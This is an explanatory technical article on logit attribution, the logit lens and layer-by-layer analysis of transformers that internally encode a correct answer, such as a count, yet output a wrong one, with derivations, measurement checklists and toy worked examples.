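# Logit attribution and layer-by-layer analysis of a transformer that does not output an answer it encodes

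## What the residual stream and the output pathway are

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, usually gives the wrong number when asked how many cats a short passage mentions. But in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) recovered the true count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) with a linear probe, a regression that predicts a number from a weighted sum of the model's internal values.

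Two methods can be used to investigate this kind of mismatch. Logit attribution measures how much each part of the network adds to the score of a possible answer. Layer-by-layer analysis identifies the layers and text positions at which the answer can be read from the network's intermediate values. Both rely on the structure of the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. The parts of a transformer communicate by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to a shared running sum, and the output is a very simple function of the final sum.

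### Tokens, positions and the running sum

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Qwen3-8B has one of 151,936. Each token of the prompt occupies a numbered position. At position *i*, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, at position *i* + 1. The computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position.

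For each position the model keeps one vector, 4,096 numbers long in Qwen3-8B. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B. Each layer adds to it twice: a set of attention heads adds its outputs, and then an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden step) adds its own. Nothing overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. At position *p*, after the last of *L* layers, it is

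$$x_p^{L} = e_p + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_p^{l,h} + m_p^{l}\Big)$$

where *e* is the embedding, *a* the output of one head and *m* the output of one MLP. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each layer, so its final state at any position is a sum of 1,189 vectors: one embedding, 1,152 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs.

A component's output in layer 3 is therefore still in the sum at layer 36, unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons, whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect if those neurons remove the information they detect.

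Individual entries of the vector mean little, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Information is stored in directions, and two components that use different directions need not interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models the embeddings and the output matrix mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves many dimensions for information that doesn't immediately affect the next token.

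### What heads and MLPs read and write

An attention head working at position *p* gives a weight to every position up to *p*, takes a linear projection of the stream at each of them, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at *p*:

$$a_p = \sum_{s \le p} A_{p,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The attention weights *A* determine which positions the head reads from. The product of the two matrices determines what the head reads there and the direction of the result it writes at *p*. The formula omits the rescaling of the stream before each component reads it. A head's internal dimension is small, often 64 or 128, so the head carries only a small part of the information at the source position.

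An MLP reads the stream only at its own position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) contrasts MLPs, which compute at a single position, with attention, which aggregates across positions. Only attention can therefore move information between positions. The mentions of cats are spread across the passage, so no MLP can count them until attention heads have brought the evidence together at one position.

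### From the last state to the next token

After the last layer two operations remain. The first is the final normalisation. Qwen3-8B uses a version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight; GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. The second is the unembedding, the output matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's logit, its raw score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

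$$z_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x_p^{L}), \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Under greedy decoding, the model emits the token with the highest logit. The output pathway runs from the last layer's state at the relevant position, through the normalisation and the unembedding, to the logits. It is a fixed linear map except for the scale factor in the normalisation, which varies with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. The model therefore cannot do any more complex computation on the state after the last layer.

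A toy example shows how the final state can encode an answer that the model does not output. Let the normalised final state be (1, 2, 3), and let the true count be 3. Suppose the row of *W<sub>U</sub>* for the token "3" is (2, 1, 0) and the row for "4" is (1, 2, 0). The logits are then 4 for "3" and 5 for "4", and if these are the only tokens in the vocabulary, softmax gives "4" a probability of 0.73. The third entry of the state equals the true count, so a probe trained to read that entry will be right. But both rows have a zero in that position, so changing the entry would not change either logit. Exact zeros are unlikely in a real *W<sub>U</sub>*.

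*RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on which video language models count repeated actions, relies on the simplicity of the output pathway. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the final-layer state that the output matrix receives, and the classifier counted more accurately than the models' own answers. They conclude that any count the classifier recovers is also available to the output matrix, in the form that the matrix takes as input. This is correct in a limited sense, because the classifier and the output matrix are both linear. But the classifier learned its weights from 1,000 labelled clips, whereas the model's earlier training had already set the rows of *W<sub>U</sub>*, so those rows may not point in the same directions as the classifier's.

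### Why one position produces the answer

The model can run the output pathway at every position, and it does so in training. When it answers a question, only the result at the last prompt token matters, because it produces the first token of the reply. This position is called the answer position. In Garcia's prompts, it comes at the end of "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." The final state at an earlier word, such as "cats" in the third sentence, predicts the token that follows it in the passage, which the prompt already contains.

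So a count that the model has assembled at the third sentence can affect the answer only if an attention head carries it to the answer position, directly or through positions in between. The head must also be in a later layer than the component that wrote the count. In Qwen3-8B, heads in layers 31 to 36 can read what layer 30 writes at an earlier position, but no head can read what layer 36, the last layer, writes there.

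A claim that a model "encodes" an answer should therefore specify a position. Garcia's main R² comes from vectors averaged over every mention of the animal in the passage, and this average doesn't exist at any single position. That result alone would leave failed transport open as an explanation, but Garcia also reports near-perfect decoding at the last prompt token, which makes failed transport unlikely in that case.

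### Why only differences between logits matter

Add the same number *c* to every logit, and the factor *e<sup>c</sup>* appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels. The probabilities stay exactly as they were. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends on the gap between their logits alone:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\,z_a - z_b}$$

A logit of 14 for the correct answer can thus be judged high or low only by comparison with other logits. Similarly, if a component raises the correct answer's logit by 2 but raises every other digit's logit by 2 as well, it favors digits over commas and line breaks but does not help the model choose between "3" and "4". This is a risk in Qwen3-8B, where Garcia found that the unembedding rows of the nine digits have an average cosine similarity of 0.735 (1 would mean identical directions), so anything written along their common direction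 raises all nine logits.

The measurement depends on what the answer is compared with. Chen and colleagues subtract the average of all rows of *W<sub>U</sub>* from the answer's row, which gives a component's effect on the answer's logit relative to the average logit across the vocabulary. When the model answers wrongly, a more specific comparison is with the competitor, the token that the model preferred. The margin is the correct token's logit minus the competitor's. An explanation of the error has to account for this margin, which is −1 in the toy case.

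### Where the methods came from

The logit lens applies a model's output pathway to each intermediate state as if it were the last. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this method using a 48-layer GPT-2. Early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses. By the middle of the network, the eventual answer was often already among the top candidates, and later layers refined their order.

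According to the post, the activations probably hold other information that a list of token scores cannot show. In one of its examples, the words "when people say plasma" appear twice in the text, yet the lens shows the second "plasma" as the model's guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word before then, in a form or at a position that the lens did not pick up.

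A year later, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used the same linear structure to study the sum's individual terms. Because the final state is a sum of outputs, each head's output can be multiplied by the unembedding separately to give the amount that head adds to a token's logit. They called this the head's logit effect. Their worked examples were toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left normalisation out of the main equations. In a full-sized model, the logits can still be split this way, with MLP outputs as further terms, if the normalisation scale factor is held at its value from the run being analysed. Tracing a contribution further back is harder, because the non-linear function inside an MLP can't be split into separate terms as the stream can.

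### Contribution, decodability and use

Three similar questions about a wrong output can have different answers: whether a given component adds to the correct answer's logit, whether the correct answer can be decoded from a given state, and whether the decoded information changes the model's output.

Attribution calculates each component's contribution to the logit from a single run of the model. A component can make a large contribution that has little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". They used a method that starts with each component's contribution to the logit and passes credit back to the components that fed into it. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts without the task. On those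 controls, credit fell sharply for the heads that earlier interventions had tied to the task. The first-layer components behaved more like a constant offset than part of the reasoning.

Lenses and probes test whether information is decodable, and the cat-counting case is not the only one in which a model fails to output a count that can be decoded. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) covers seven models that count the items in a list. On the prompts that a model got wrong, a probe at the answer position still gave the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7 per cent of the time, and always guessing the most common count was right 11 to 26 per cent of the time. The true count was therefore decodable, but the paper does not claim that the model's own unembedding uses the coordinates that the probe found.

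Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes requires intervening in its computation. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that lenses and probes find correlations, while activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another, tests causes. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters in which a linear readout recovered a running count from the final prompt token at every depth tested. The experimenters then edited the state at that token along the readout's direction to set the count to other values, but the answer stayed the same at essentially every site in every model. This is strong evidence that the direction was not driving the answer from that position. The models might still use the count along some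 other direction, or might have already used it at earlier positions.

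## Choosing the answer token and checking that the readout is measured correctly

A margin compares two tokens at one position. If an analyst picks the wrong token or position, or extracts the final state incorrectly, a model can appear to miss an answer that it actually gives. The analyst therefore makes the choices below before using any attribution method or lens.

### The answer token and its competitor

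A word's tokens depend on the text before it. In an example from *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a software library for inspecting transformers, "London" is a single token after a space but starts with the token "Lon" without one. The two tokens have different rows in *W<sub>U</sub>* and different logits. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", a model will normally produce the version with the space, so an analyst who looks up "Lon" may find a low logit even when the model answers correctly.

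The safe method is to tokenise the prompt and the answer as one string, because tokenising them separately does not always give the same result (*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, 2025). In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study of wrong answers to factual questions, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) join the prompt, a space and the correct answer, and take the first token after the prompt's tokens as the target.

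Many answers have more than one correct form, such as "3" and "three" for a count. Ruscio and Thompson took their questions from PopQA, a dataset that lists accepted aliases for each answer, but they used only the first token of the first alias as the target. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, failed on 358 of 500 questions. Judging from their totals, the top token began another accepted alias in 24 of those cases. There may be no error to explain in such cases, so an analyst should either exclude them or use the highest-scoring alias as the target.

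The competitor in Ruscio and Thompson is the highest-scoring token that contains a letter or digit and is not the target. This rule excludes line breaks and punctuation but allows "The", "Sure" and the first tokens of other aliases. Some studies instead fix the competitor in advance, for example as the other name in a sentence with two names. This makes margins comparable across prompts, but the fixed competitor may not be the token that scored highest.

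Answers of several tokens need more care, because attribution works on one position at a time. The first token is useful only if it separates the answer from its rivals. "New York" and "New Delhi" share their first word, and a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits gives 1, 12 and 17 the same first token. The analyst can then add the shared part to the prompt and measure at the next position, where the answers diverge. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

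$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(a_k \mid \text{prompt}, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

Every extra token multiplies in another factor below 1, so this product tends to favour short answers.

A first-token score and a full-answer score can be almost equal even when they disagree on individual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the target token ranked first on 142 of the 500 questions, and the full reply was correct on 140, but only 124 questions passed both tests. On 18 questions the model began correctly and then went wrong, and on 16 it gave a correct reply that began with a different token. When Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state so that the target token ranked first in most failures, most of the full answers were still wrong.

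### The position where the answer starts

The last prompt token is the right place to measure only if the model starts its reply with the answer. Instruction-tuned models may start with "Sure" or a refusal instead. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions, comparing the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the written reply.

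On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the first-token answer and the text answer disagreed on 51.4 per cent of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 9.0 per cent for Mixtral-8x7b. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0 per cent by its text and 34.9 per cent by its first token, so the first-token method understated its accuracy by about six points. These models date from 2023 and the rates may not hold for current ones, but any model that opens its answer with a phrase has the same problem.

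Stricter prompts reduced the mismatch between first-token and written answers, but not reliably. On opinion-survey questions, telling the model to start with a single letter reduced it in five of the six models, but including a sample answer in the prompt could increase it. When the sample was "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85 per cent of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, while the written replies were spread more evenly across the options.

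Ruscio and Thompson put three solved examples before each question because base models (those without instruction tuning) often began with narration without them. To check that the answer came first, they measured the share of fully correct replies that started with the first token of an accepted alias, and required it to be more than 70 per cent. The share was 96.3 to 100 per cent in their eight main models and 94.7 to 100 per cent in five Qwen3 base models.

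This check covers only correct replies, but the analysis is about wrong ones. Only 57 of Qwen3-0.6B-Base's 500 replies were correct. A model that narrates mainly before wrong answers would pass, so someone should also read a sample of the wrong replies. If a model often opens with the same phrase, the analyst can append that phrase to the prompt and measure at the position just before the answer.

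### Full vocabulary, candidate answers or free generation

Treating the token with the highest logit in the full vocabulary as the answer matches greedy decoding, but it scores a line break or "The" as wrong, so a difference in formatting can look like a failure to produce the right count.

Comparing only the candidate answers, such as the nine digits or the letters A to D, removes that problem but can hide what the model was going to write. If the nine digits together have one per cent of the probability, the analysis explains a choice that the model never made. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenario" subject. Ranking the option letters still gives an answer to each of those questions.

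Free generation is closest to what a user sees, but it does not show whether the first token or a later one caused the error. It also needs a rule for deciding whether a text contains the answer, and mistakes in that rule can cause correct replies to be marked wrong or wrong replies to be marked correct. Ruscio and Thompson's first matching rule accepted a reply if it contained the answer or the answer contained it, and it treated an empty reply as correct. Their corrected rule changed the labels of 10 to 16 of each model's 500 replies.

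It is best to run free generation, the candidate comparison and the full-vocabulary test on the same prompts. The freely generated reply should be the basis for judging whether the model failed, since the other two tests can indicate a failure when the reply is fine. The candidate comparison then gives the margin between candidates that the analysis should explain, provided the full-vocabulary test shows that the model was choosing among those candidates at that position.

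### Rebuilding the model's logits

The analyst next checks that the cached final state reproduces the model's output. This means capturing the state just before the final normalisation, normalising it once, multiplying it by *W<sub>U</sub>*, and comparing the result with the logits the model produced for the same prompt. In exact arithmetic, the two sets of logits would be identical.

An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's own study would have failed this check. A standard logit-lens loop applies the final normalisation to every hidden state the software returns. In common libraries the last of these states is already normalised, so their code normalised it twice. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* warns that some models process the last hidden state before returning it, so the analyst has to test each model.

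A second normalisation might seem harmless, since the vector already has a standard size. The problem is the learned weights. With *g* for those weights, ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and the root-mean-square version that Qwen3 uses, one pass gives *y* and two passes give *y′*:

$$y = \frac{g \odot x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad y' = \frac{g \odot y}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)} = \frac{g \odot g \odot x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)\,\mathrm{RMS}(y)}$$

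Dividing by RMS(*y*) scales all the logits by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Multiplying by *g* again scales some entries more than others, which can change the order. In the earlier toy example, the normalised state (1, 2, 3) gave logits of 4 for the correct token "3" and 5 for "4". If the learned weights are (5, 2, 15/7), a second pass gives 6.48 for "3" and 6.02 for "4", and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model answers correctly.

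Ruscio and Thompson compared normalising once with normalising twice on 50 prompts per model. The rebuilt logits had the same top token as the model's own in 96 to 100 per cent of cases with one normalisation, but only 16 to 88 per cent with two. Agreement after two normalisations was lowest for Qwen2.5-3B, although its logits still had a mean correlation of 0.956 with the model's own. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the readout is correct, because the top few tokens can change order while most of the vocabulary keeps roughly the right scores.

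Under double normalisation, agreement was even lower for the newer Qwen3 base models, at 0 to 34 per cent. After the correction it rose to 98 to 100 per cent, and every remaining disagreement was an exact tie in the model's own logits. Ties occur easily in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which these models ran, because it can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. The largest differences between rebuilt and native logits were 0.06 to 0.12, which is about what such rounding would produce and too small to count as a failure.

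The error distorted every final-layer quantity in the study's earlier version. That version had divided the models into two types, partly because raising the correct answer's score to a level typical of successes almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's output. In the corrected study, the same kind of edit put the right token first in 90.7 per cent of that model's failures, and the researchers withdrew the division. They had also changed the prompts and the item selection, so the extraction error may not explain the whole difference.

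Double normalisation is particularly misleading in layer-by-layer work because it affects only the last point on the plot. If an answer ranks high until the second-last layer and double normalisation then lowers its rank, the model appears to encode the answer but not output it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, avoids the problem by normalising a state only if it is not already the output of a normalisation layer.

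Other software faults can have similar effects. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library changed the output of Qwen and Llama layers from a tuple (a list of objects) to a single tensor, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. Libraries that reimplement a model from scratch can also differ slightly from the original. *nnterp* tests each model when it loads, for example by checking that the outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks, not guarantees, so rebuilding the logits is still necessary.

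### Correct logits with the wrong labels

Even if the logits match perfectly, the analyst may have assigned them to the wrong tokens, because the comparison matches values index by index and does not check which token each index stands for.

Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, built a model with this property to study a privacy technique. They renumbered every token in GPT-2's vocabulary with a fixed random permutation, then trained a GPT-2-small model of 124 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

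The permutation does not hurt the model's performance, because the model only receives token numbers and can learn a row of *W<sub>U</sub>* for each new number. Anyone with the secret map can turn the model's output back into text. An analyst who uses the ordinary GPT-2 vocabulary would look up the wrong row for nearly every word, and the correct answer would seem to be missing even when the model had ranked it first.

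Florencio and Barton used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary" and the competitor is "John". In the standard GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (the first number is the layer) added most to the margin, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced it. The paper reports broadly the same pattern in the permuted model. Activation patching showed a larger difference between the models. In the standard model, the relevant information had reached the last token by about layer 8, whereas in the permuted model the effects were more diffuse and layers 9 to 11 were still changing the result.

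Florencio and Barton attribute this difference to the permutation, but their design can't support that conclusion. The standard model was trained on different data, and they did not train a twin on the same text with ordinary numbering. Their explanation is also doubtful in theory, because each token's embedding starts with random values and renumbering the tokens only changes which values each one gets. A twin should differ from the permuted model no more than two ordinary training runs differ from each other.

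The results for individual heads also conflict. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 look important in the permuted model's attribution, but patching them no longer has a consistent positive effect. It would also be surprising if heads with the same numbers had the same function in two separately trained networks. The residual-stream patching results are averaged over only eight prompts. The researchers used the original model's HellaSwag score of 0.2955 as a training target. Guessing scores 0.25 on this four-option test, so matching the target is weak evidence of equal ability.

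These limits don't affect the point about labels, which follows from the permutation itself. A more ordinary version of the mistake is to load a related model's tokenizer. The best control is to run the whole analysis on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the target token does not usually rank first on those prompts, the measurement is wrong.

### Checklist for a real failure

1. The full reply is wrong under every accepted alias, and it is neither empty nor a refusal.
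2. The target is the answer's first token in the jointly tokenised string, or the first token at which the answer differs from its rivals.
3. The competitor is a wrong answer, not an opening phrase or the start of another alias.
4. The model gives its answer at the measured position in wrong replies as well as correct ones.
5. Logits rebuilt with a single normalisation have the same top token as the native logits, apart from ties.
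6. The top index decodes to the first token of the model's actual reply.
7. The native margin is negative by more than the rounding error.

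## Splitting the answer's logit into contributions from heads, MLPs and layers

If a failure passes these checks, the analyst still has to explain the negative margin. Direct logit attribution splits the margin into a sum of terms, one for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, describes the method as an extension of the logit lens, applied to the separate terms of the residual-stream sum instead of its running total.

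### Deriving a component's contribution

Let *x* be the final state at the answer position, before the final normalisation. Let *s* be the scale that the normalisation divides by, and γ its learned weights (*g* in the previous section). In Qwen3-8B, *s* is the root mean square of *x*. The margin between the correct token *a* and the competitor *b* is

$$M = z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot\frac{\gamma \odot x}{s}$$

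The state *x* is the sum of the component outputs *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. So if *s* keeps the value it had in this run, the margin splits exactly:

$$M = \sum_i D_i, \qquad D_i = (w_a - w_b)\cdot\frac{\gamma \odot c_i}{s}$$

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the direct contribution of component *i*.

For GPT-2's LayerNorm, the analyst first subtracts from each *c<sub>i</sub>* its own mean, and *s* becomes the standard deviation of *x*. LayerNorm's learned constant β also adds a term, (*w<sub>a</sub>* − *w<sub>b</sub>*) · β, that belongs to no component. GPT-2's attention layers and MLPs have constants too. An analyst can list these separately or count them with their layer, but without them the contributions will not add up to the logit difference.

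In practice it is easier to compute one vector for each prompt, the margin direction *u* = γ ⊙ (*w<sub>a</sub>* − *w<sub>b</sub>*)/*s*, and take its dot product with every component's output. A component has a direct contribution only if part of its output lies along *u*.

The sum should then match the model's own margin. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran this check on prompts that list sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and leave the last sentence for the model to label. The sum differed from the model's margin by 0.045 on average in Qwen3-4B-Base and by 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B-Base. Both models ran in bfloat16, so rounding could explain gaps of that size. A match shows that the sum includes every component, but not what each component does.

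### What a fixed scale leaves out

The scale *s* depends on the whole final state, so every component affects it a little. Attribution ignores this. If the analyst subtracts a component's output from the final state and normalises again, the scale changes from *s* to *s′* and, leaving bias terms aside, the new margin is

$$M' = (M - D)\,\frac{s}{s'}$$

The true direct effect is *M* − *M′*, and it differs from the attributed value *D* by

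$$(M - M') - D = (M - D)\left(1 - \frac{s}{s'}\right)$$

If a component's output is exactly half of the final state, attribution gives it half of the margin. But removing it halves both the state and the scale used to normalise it, so the normalised state and the margin stay the same. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in video classifiers that are state-space models, not transformers, but also normalise before the output. Between 32 and 44 per cent of the readout direction responded only to changes in the stream's length. *READ* replaces the fixed direction with a gradient averaged over the change that each block makes to the stream.

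The size of the error in a language model depends on what the analyst measures. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. They also trained a version of the model with a constant in place of LayerNorm's variable scale, and its gap was zero.

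That experiment used only the correct token's logit. By the formula above, the error should be smaller for margins, because it is proportional to *M* − *D*, the part of the score that comes from other components. If removing a head changes the scale by 2 per cent and the head's own contribution is small, the error is about 0.4 for a single logit of 20 and about 0.016 for a margin of −0.8.

As with double normalisation, changing the scale alone cannot reverse the order of two tokens, though a large β term could allow it in LayerNorm models. If a model outputs "4" where "3" is correct, some component must have written along the margin direction. Neurons that act only through the normalisation scale can make the model more or less confident in "4", but they can't have put it ahead of "3".

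### Grouping by layer, head and source token

Contributions are additive, so an analyst can sum them in whatever groups suit the question. Gao and Gao grouped them by bands of layers. On prompts with twelve labelled examples, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average margin of +0.68. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 of this, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11.

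They then flipped the class in the prompt, which changed the margin by −1.33, enough to put the other label ahead. Comparing the two runs removes whatever a component adds regardless of the prompt. The two attention bands contributed −1.12 and −0.36 to the change, and the late MLPs contributed +0.25. The change was spread over many heads, with half of it coming from 14 heads and 80 per cent from 46.

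An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies that by the output projection *W<sub>O</sub>*, which mixes them. To split the layer's contribution by head, the analyst has to take each head's slice before this multiplication and multiply it by that head's own block of *W<sub>O</sub>*. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that zeroing slices after the projection gave per-head effects almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The experiment concerned ablation, which removes a component's output, but slicing at the wrong point would corrupt attribution for the same reason.

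The choice of unit also affects summary figures. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), attention's apparent share of the credit was two thirds higher when the unit was a whole head rather than each of its 64 channels. The signed total for an attention layer is the same either way, so it is safer to compare across studies than a share.

A head's contribution also splits by the position it reads from. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalised state that the head reads at position *j*, and *A<sub>p,j</sub>* is its attention weight from the answer position *p*, then position *j* contributes

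$$D_{h,j} = A_{p,j}\; u \cdot (W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j)$$

A head's contribution to the answer's logit can differ sharply from its attention weight. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives those words a weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to the answer's logit, while the other gives them 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

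*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums such terms over whole spans of text. In the cat-counting task, an analyst could add up the terms for the positions that mention cats and compare the total with that for the rest of the passage. These terms measure the contribution of each position rather than of the word there, because by the middle layers the state at the third "cats" may hold information from every earlier sentence.

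Gema and colleagues used heads' contributions to the answer's logit to find those that retrieve an answer from a long text. They scored each head by its contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads that also had large contributions, but mostly from irrelevant text, hardly changed the ROUGE-L score.

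This suggests that the size of a head's contribution alone is a poor guide to its importance for the task. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers disabled a head by replacing its query vector with an average one. That changes only where the head attends, so a head that writes nearly the same thing wherever it attends would go on writing it.

### A worked example with four dimensions

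The model in this example has a residual stream with four entries and no final normalisation, so *s* = 1 and γ has no effect. The row of *W<sub>U</sub>* for "7" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the row for "5" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The right answer is sometimes 7 and sometimes 5, but to keep the signs simple, the table always shows contributions to the logit of "7" minus the logit of "5".

| Component | Output when the answer is 7 | Output when the answer is 5 | Contribution, answer 7 | Contribution, answer 5 |
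|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Head | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Sum** | (0.3, 1.1, 3, 0) | (0.3, 1.1, −3, 0) | **−0.8** | **−0.8** |
| Later MLP, second version only | (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | (−1.5, 0, 0, 0) | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Sum, second version** | (1.8, 1.1, 3, 0) | (−1.2, 1.1, −3, 0) | **+0.7** | **−2.3** |

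In the first version, the model always outputs "5", because its logits are 0.3 for "7" and 1.1 for "5" whatever the right answer is. As in the earlier toy example, a probe could still read the answer from the third entry, which is 3 when the answer is 7 and −3 when it is 5. The head that writes this entry contributes nothing to the margin, and removing its output leaves the margin at −0.8.

The second version adds a later MLP that reads the third entry and writes half of it into the first entry. The margin rises to +0.7 when the answer is 7, and the model now answers both kinds of prompt correctly. The head's direct contribution is still exactly zero, but removing the head's output now sets the later MLP's output to zero, and the margin returns to −0.8. So the head's total effect is 1.5 when the answer is 7, all of it through the later MLP.

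Attribution can't distinguish these two heads, but it does show why the first version makes an error. The only contribution comes from the MLP, and it is −0.8 regardless of the answer.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions that go wrong because the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. They measured how much each layer's MLP added to the written sign's lead over the other sign, separately for plus and minus. In Qwen2.5-72B, the MLP in layer 75 pushed towards minus whichever sign the model wrote. On determinants where the model correctly wrote plus, this MLP reduced the plus sign's lead by 1.02 on average. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP in layer 79 instead pushed towards the sign the model wrote. Averaging over all the prompts would have made this difference harder to see.

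### What a zero contribution can mean

The head in the example writes an output of size 3, but it contributes zero to the margin because that output has no component along the margin direction. The embedding also contributes zero, but because it adds 0.2 to both logits, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well as at their difference.

A contribution of zero can also be the sum of large terms that cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits each layer's contribution into features, which are directions that a second trained network associates with groups of related tokens. In one example, ordinary attribution gave the final layer a total of +0.7. Features for verifying and checking contributed +3.5 in that layer, and other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, offset most of it.

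Trędowicz and colleagues measure cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the summed contributions by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and close to 0 when they cancel. For that final layer it can be at most 0.7/(3.5 + 2.8), or 0.11. The ratio only shows cancellation between units the analyst has separated, so an MLP with a near-zero contribution may need splitting into neurons or features before the opposing terms appear.

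A component's contributions can also cancel out when averaged over prompts, and which components cancel depends on how the analyst defines the margin. Suppose half the prompts in the second version have the answer 7 and half have the answer 5. If the margin is the logit of "7" minus that of "5", the first MLP contributes −0.8 on average and the later MLP contributes 0. If the margin is the correct token's logit minus the wrong one's, the first MLP averages 0 and the later one +1.5. An analyst who reports only the "7" minus "5" average would miss the later MLP, which brings the answer to the output, while one who reports only the correct-minus-wrong average would miss the first MLP's constant contribution toward "5".

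### When a later component erases the write

A component may write along the margin direction and have its output removed before the last layer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a 4-layer transformer with a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They tracked how much of a component's output *c* remained in the stream *x* at each later point, using the projection ratio

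$$\mathrm{PR}(x, c) = \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left along its direction. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 2 in layer 0 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of the layer 0 head's output.

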